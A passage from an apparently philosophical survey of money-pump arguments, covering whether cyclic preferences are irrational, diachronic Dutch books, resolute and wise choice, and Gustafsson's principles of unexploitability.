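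Gustafsson replies that if we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, we can make any series of choices consistent with a requirement such as acyclicity. He therefore proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. He also argues that it is irrational to care whether one could have kept A. His reply depends on this claim, because someone who thinks it reasonable to mind paying for nothing can accept his rule and still treat the outcomes as different.

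The pump also relies on a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that what it is rational to choose at a node depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach from there. At node 2, for example, it must not matter that she has just turned down a chance to pay for A. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions why anyone should find money pumps convincing when they rest on such unrealistic assumptions. An agent who remembered why she refused the first offer might go on refusing in order to keep A, as a resolute agent would.

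## Does the self-defeating choice show that cyclic preferences are irrational?

Rabinowicz grants that an agent with cyclic preferences can defeat her own ends, but he doubts that this makes her preferences irrational. He argues that we can judge an attitude by its consequences or by its grounds, and that a full assessment needs both. Someone who has good reasons for preferring one box of ornaments to another may have preferences that are reasonable despite their bad consequences. To infer irrationality from those consequences alone, we would have to hold that only consequences can justify an attitude, which he finds too extreme.

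### A reasonable belief that loses money

Rabinowicz compares cyclic preferences with violations of Reflection, a principle about belief that Bas van Fraassen discussed in 1984. Reflection requires a person's present probabilities to agree with her later ones, so on the supposition that she will later give a claim a probability of ½, she should give it ½ now.

This is bad advice for people who have reason to distrust their later selves. Suppose a woman fears that someone will brainwash her into doubting a claim, H. Let E be the event that she comes to give H a probability of ½. She now gives E a probability of 1/5, and H a probability of ¾ conditional on E. She violates Reflection, and seems reasonable in doing so.

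But van Fraassen showed that anyone who violates Reflection is vulnerable to a diachronic Dutch book. This is a series of bets, spread over time, that the person finds acceptable one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. Rabinowicz uses an example from David Christensen:

1. Today, she buys a bet on E. It costs 1 and pays 5 if E happens.
2. Today, she also buys a bet on H for 15. It pays 20 if H is true, but the bookmaker refunds the price if E does not happen.
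3. Later, if E has happened, she sells the bookmaker a bet on H for 10. She must pay him 20 if H is true.

Each price is fair by her probabilities at the time, since 1/5 of 5 is 1, ¾ of 20 is 15, and ½ of 20 is 10. Yet she always loses 1:

| What happens | Bet on E | Bet on H she buys | Bet on H she sells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E is false | −1 | Refunded | No offer | −1 |
| E and H are true | +4 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
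| E is true, H is false | +4 | −15 | +10 | −1 |

Foresight does not protect her from a persistent bookmaker, who is like the exploiter who repeats his offers. Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1993 that such a bookmaker would offer to buy the last bet whatever she did today.

Suppose he also adds a reward of 0.1 for every bet she accepts. If she refuses today's bets, she still has a 1/5 chance of later selling a bet for 10 that she now values at 15, so her expected loss from refusing is 0.98, even with the reward. Taking today's bets will lose her 0.7 if E happens and 0.8 if it does not. She prefers the certain loss, so she takes them.

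Rabinowicz concludes that if it can be rational to violate Reflection despite this loss, then the fact that an agent can be exploited does not by itself prove that the agent is irrational. Cyclic preferences may then also be rational, even though an agent who has them can be exploited.

Rabinowicz notes a reply, which he credits to Magnus Jiborn and Edward McClennen. The woman loses money because she expects her judgement to get worse, but an agent with cyclic preferences has no such expectation, because her preferences will be the same at every node. This reply weakens the analogy considerably. The example still refutes the general claim that only irrational people are exploitable in this way, but it does not show that cyclic preferences are reasonable. To show that, Rabinowicz has to rely on how such preferences arise and on a view about what rationality requires over time.

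### Choosing from all the outcomes at once

What would the agent do if she had to pick from the whole set of outcomes, instead of comparing two at a time?

If an agent with cyclic preferences has to choose from A, B and C, she prefers another option to whichever one she picks. Isaac Levi concluded that she cannot choose rationally. He thought that this was the real problem with cyclic preferences, and that we can see it without a money pump.

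Rabinowicz replies that this assumes too close a link between preferences and choices from larger sets. On his account, to prefer A to B is to regard only A as worthy of choice when A and B are the only options. This leaves open which options are worthy of choice when C is also available. He calls a cycle benign if at least one option is worthy of choice from the whole set, and vicious if none is.

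One of his examples of a benign cycle is people taking a short cut across a lawn. Each extra crossing saves time and does no visible damage, so it always seems better to allow one more. But after enough crossings the lawn looks so bad that no crossings would have been better. The preferences form a cycle, yet stopping just before the damage outweighs the time saved is a sensible choice from the whole set.

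Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, makes a similar point against Gustafsson's 2013 argument, which resembles Levi's. Levy borrows an example from John Broome, in which Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains. If he could do any of the three, he might happily choose Rome, which seems cultured rather than cowardly.

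One can object that Maurice's preferences are not really cyclic, because staying at home is a different option when the alternative is mountaineering. Levy answers that even if an agent has no good reason to regard an option differently depending on what it is paired with, she may still regard it differently when all three options are available. This is less convincing, because if it makes no difference whether she rejected A or B to have C, it is hard to see why it should matter that she rejected both.

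A rule that Gustafsson takes from Thomas Schwartz shows more exactly how an agent could choose from a cycle. The rule excludes an option X only if she prefers some other option both to X and to everything she prefers X to. In the standard money pump, the rule allows A, B and C but excludes A−, because she prefers A both to A− and to everything she prefers A− to.

Rabinowicz also holds that nobody would choose A− from the whole set, because it is worse than A in one respect and the same in every other. He says this about the pump with repeated offers, but his reasoning also applies to the 2001 centipede, where the four outcomes are A, B + $10, C + $20 and A + $30. A differs from A + $30 only in lacking the $30, so an agent choosing from all four at once would not pick it. Schwartz's rule gives the same result. It excludes A and allows the other three, provided she prefers A + $30 to B + $10,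 as she presumably does since she prefers even plain A to B + $10. By deciding on one offer at a time, she therefore ends up with the only outcome she would certainly not have chosen from the full set.

If her cycle is vicious, however, she may be better off deciding on one offer at a time. She would have no rational choice if she faced the full set, but she can still choose rationally at each node of the centipede because she is comparing only two outcomes.

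### Resolute and wise choice

McClennen used such losses to argue that agents should not reason backward. A resolute agent surveys all the outcomes she could reach, adopts a plan that leads to one worthy of choice, and keeps to it. If her preference cycle is benign, no money pump can exploit her.

Rabinowicz asks what makes the agent stick to her plan. Suppose that in the pump with repeated offers, she plans to make two trades, finish with B and refuse to pay for A. At the start she prefers A− to B, so the last offer ought to tempt her. McClennen argued in his 1990 book that adopting the plan changes her evaluations, so that she prefers B by the time the offer comes.

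In the centipede, a resolute agent could plan to accept all three offers and finish with A + $30. She would need resolve only at the last node, where she has to give up C + $20 for A + $30, which she likes less. At the earlier nodes, if she trusts herself to carry out the plan, she is choosing between A + $30 and either A or B + $10, and she prefers A + $30 to both.

Under Rabinowicz's 1995 proposal, wise choice, an agent considers only the plans that she expects she would carry out if she adopted them, and chooses the best of these. If she expects to give in at the last node of the centipede, accepting all three offers is not a feasible plan for her. Nor is stopping at C + $20, because at node 2 she would rather keep B + $10. That leaves A and B + $10. She prefers A, so she refuses the first offer, as backward induction prescribes. If she can keep to the plan of accepting all three offers,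 A + $30 becomes feasible and she has no reason to settle for A alone.

Rabinowicz agrees with McClennen that resoluteness is good to have, but he denies that rationality requires it. People differ in self-control, partly because of training and perhaps partly because of their genes, and it usually works better over short periods than long ones. What an agent should decide now depends on what she believes and values now. Her ability to control her later choices is one of the facts she has to take into account, and she can still decide rationally if she lacks it.

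Rabinowicz compares the agent with cyclic preferences to a couple who share their assets but make decisions separately. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. Neither has cyclic preferences. An exploiter can offer the wife C for the couple's A, then offer the husband B for C, and finally offer the wife A for B and a small payment. The couple now have A again and less money, although both saw what was happening and neither acted irrationally. It would be better if they coordinated, but we cannot demand that either of them do so to count as rational. He thinks the same is true of one person at different times.

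Brian Hedden similarly compares money pumps to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two rational players end up with an outcome both like less than one they could have reached together. Gustafsson replies that there would be no dilemma if the players had the same preferences. In a money pump, the agent has the same preferences throughout and knows at each node what she chose earlier, so we should expect her to be able to coordinate with herself.

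This also counts against the example of the couple, because the husband and wife disagree about B and C, whereas the agent never disagrees with her earlier self about any pair of options. But she faces a different pair at each node, and if her preferences are cyclic, that is enough to take her round the circle without any disagreement. A defender of the money pump will say that this is what is wrong with cyclic preferences.

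### Levi's objection and the price of deciding piecemeal

Levi thought cyclic preferences irrational but denied that a money pump could show it. In a 2002 paper, he argued that the agent never rejects an available option that dominates the one she takes, meaning one that would turn out better whatever happened. In the pump with repeated offers, she would do better to refuse every offer. But at the first node she can only accept or refuse the first offer, and she can predict but not control what she will do later.

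Levi therefore said that the pump merely "taxed" her for her preferences. She could avoid the tax by changing them, but he compared this to the fox deciding that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Rationality does not require her to adapt her preferences to her circumstances in this way. He made the same objection to Skyrms's persistent bookmaker.

The objection applies equally to the centipede. Accepting all three offers would be better than keeping A, but if the agent cannot control her later choices, she does not have that option at any single node.

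Rabinowicz defended another reading of such arguments in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) and developed it further in 2014. On this reading, we suppose that the agent could decide on the whole series of offers at the start, but instead decides on each one as it comes. Rabinowicz calls this disunified decision-making. She need not be short-sighted, since she may predict all her later choices correctly. If she decided on the whole series together, she would not accept every trade in the money pump, because a simple calculation would show that refusing them all would leave her with the same thing and more money.

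Levi answered in 2006 that if the agent can decide on the whole series, it is irrational for her to ignore that option. The fault would then lie in how she deliberates, and the money pump would still not show that her preferences are irrational.

Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much. However carefully people deliberate, they leave out more detailed or extended versions of their options. He suggests two weaker requirements. The options an agent considers should cover everything she might do, and if she considers a dominated option, she should also consider at least one option that dominates it.

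An agent who decides on one offer at a time can meet both requirements. She considers accepting the current offer and refusing it, and she must do one or the other. She ignores the option of refusing all the offers, which dominates accepting them all, but she isn't considering accepting them all either.

On this reading, money pumps support the advice to avoid cyclic preferences if you are going to decide piecemeal. In the centipede, the agent misses out on $30 because she combines cyclic preferences with piecemeal decisions. She could avoid this by giving up her preferences or by deciding on the whole series at once, but Rabinowicz thinks that both can have drawbacks. Deciding on everything in advance is often inconvenient, and may be impossible for people with limited self-control. He concludes that the advice is useful to nearly everyone but does not show that acyclic preferences are rational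 in themselves.

### Gustafsson's case against the preferences

When Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published the Upfront Money Pump in 2020, they did not discuss whether it shows that cyclic preferences are irrational, and said that this would need another paper. Gustafsson argued in his 2022 book that it does.

He grants that paying at the first node seems rational for someone with cyclic preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves. He accepts Levi's observation that the agent can secure A− but not A. He counts this against her preferences, because she cannot secure A only because their cycle would lead her to trade it away.

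His argument for irrationality rests mainly on two principles:

- **The Principle of Unexploitability** says that it is irrational to pay an exploiter, knowingly, for something one could have kept by walking away from all his offers.
- **The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability** says that if some preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in any possible situation, then it is irrational to have them in every situation.

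According to Gustafsson, whether someone is rational should not depend on the situation she is in, so cyclic preferences cannot be defended on the ground that few people will ever meet an exploiter. He also denies that their good effects can justify them, because he is not arguing that acyclic preferences are useful.

Rabinowicz has reason to resist the first principle, because it assesses a whole series of choices, while he thinks that rationality applies to each choice as the agent makes it. His example of the woman who fears brainwashing may also be a counterexample. If refusing all the bets counts as a plan she could have followed, the principle seems to imply that she is irrational too. Gustafsson could reply that her opinions change, whereas the agent's preferences in his cases stay the same, but he would then need to explain why the principle doesn't apply when an agent's opinions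 change.

Johanna Thoma raised a related problem in 2020. She argued that money-pump arguments need two standards, which can conflict. The first, that an agent should serve the preferences she has at each moment, justifies backward induction. The second, that she should do well by her preferences over everything that was open to her at the start, justifies criticising the whole series of choices. Gustafsson replies that the standards never conflict for agents who satisfy expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational preference under risk. If other agents cannot meet both, he takes that as a sign that they are irrational. This reply will persuade only those who already accept both standards, and Rabinowicz does not accept that an agent must meet the second.

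Gustafsson also rejects resolute choice as a way out. He distinguishes six accounts of how an agent might keep to a plan:

| How she keeps to the plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| She follows it even when she prefers not to. | It is irrational to choose against one's overall preference at the time. |
| Adopting it changes her preferences. | If she needs new preferences to escape the loss, the old ones were at fault. |
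| Adopting it makes her unable to deviate. | People can still abandon their plans. If they couldn't, adopting one would be an extra option that the original problem does not contain. |
| She has a further preference for being steadfast. | Her overall preferences should already include this. |
| She cares whether she keeps to it, so doing so is part of the outcome. | Having once adopted a plan is no reason to care about it. |
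| She follows it unless she prefers to deviate. | This does not stop the Upfront Money Pump. |

The last account comes from Rabinowicz's 1995 paper. The objection to changing one's preferences is most damaging to McClennen, whose 1990 book relies on such changes.

The objection to following a plan against one's preferences is less decisive. Suppose an agent with cyclic preferences plans to refuse every offer in the Upfront Money Pump. At the last node, she would have to keep A although she prefers C. Gustafsson points out that she already preferred C to A when she made the plan. But if her cycle is benign, she may also have judged A worthy of choice from the whole set. A resolute agent would keep A because of that judgement. Gustafsson's principle of Decision-Tree Separability rules this out.

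In 2017, Arif Ahmed proposed another defence, which he calls self-regulation. Where she can, the agent avoids any option that might lead to an outcome she would not have chosen from the full set. In the Upfront Money Pump, she would refuse to pay for A.

Gustafsson designed another pump for agents like this. The agent starts with a lottery ticket that gives her A, B or C with equal probability. She can pay a little now to keep the ticket and receive no more offers. If she refuses, the exploiter will wait for the draw and then offer to swap her prize for the item she prefers to it, in return for two small payments. She would accept, so refusing leads to another equal lottery over A, B and C, but with two payments instead of one. She would not have chosen either result from the full set of options, because keeping the ticket for free is better than both. Self-regulation therefore cannot help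 her, and she pays now.

Herlitz (2020), in *Non-transitive better than relations and rational choice*, argues that if we have compelling enough reasons to accept that "better than" is not transitive, we should revise how we make decisions rather than give up the views that led us to accept it. He writes about what is better rather than what people prefer, but like Rabinowicz he gives weight to the reasons for a ranking as well as its bad consequences. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, complains that recent writers still overlook money pumps that foresight cannot stop. There he mainly defends the claim that agents with cyclic preferences are exploitable. On whether this makes them irrational, he adds only that paying for what one could keep for free "sure seems dumb".

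Gustafsson's book also affects what we can conclude from the 2001 centipede, because he denies that forgoing a sure benefit is in itself a sign of irrationality. He imagines an endless series of offers, each adding to the agent's money. If she never stops accepting them, she must return it all and pay extra. If she stops at any point, she could have had more by accepting one more offer. She therefore forgoes a sure benefit whatever she does, even though there is nothing wrong with preferring more money to less.

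This example depends on the series being endless. In a finite series without uncertainty, an agent who can rank all the outcomes will always get the best one available by reasoning backward. So we could say that forgoing a sure benefit in a finite series is irrational, which would count against the agent in the centipede but not against ordinary preferences. Rabinowicz could still reply that each of her choices is rational given what she expects to do next.
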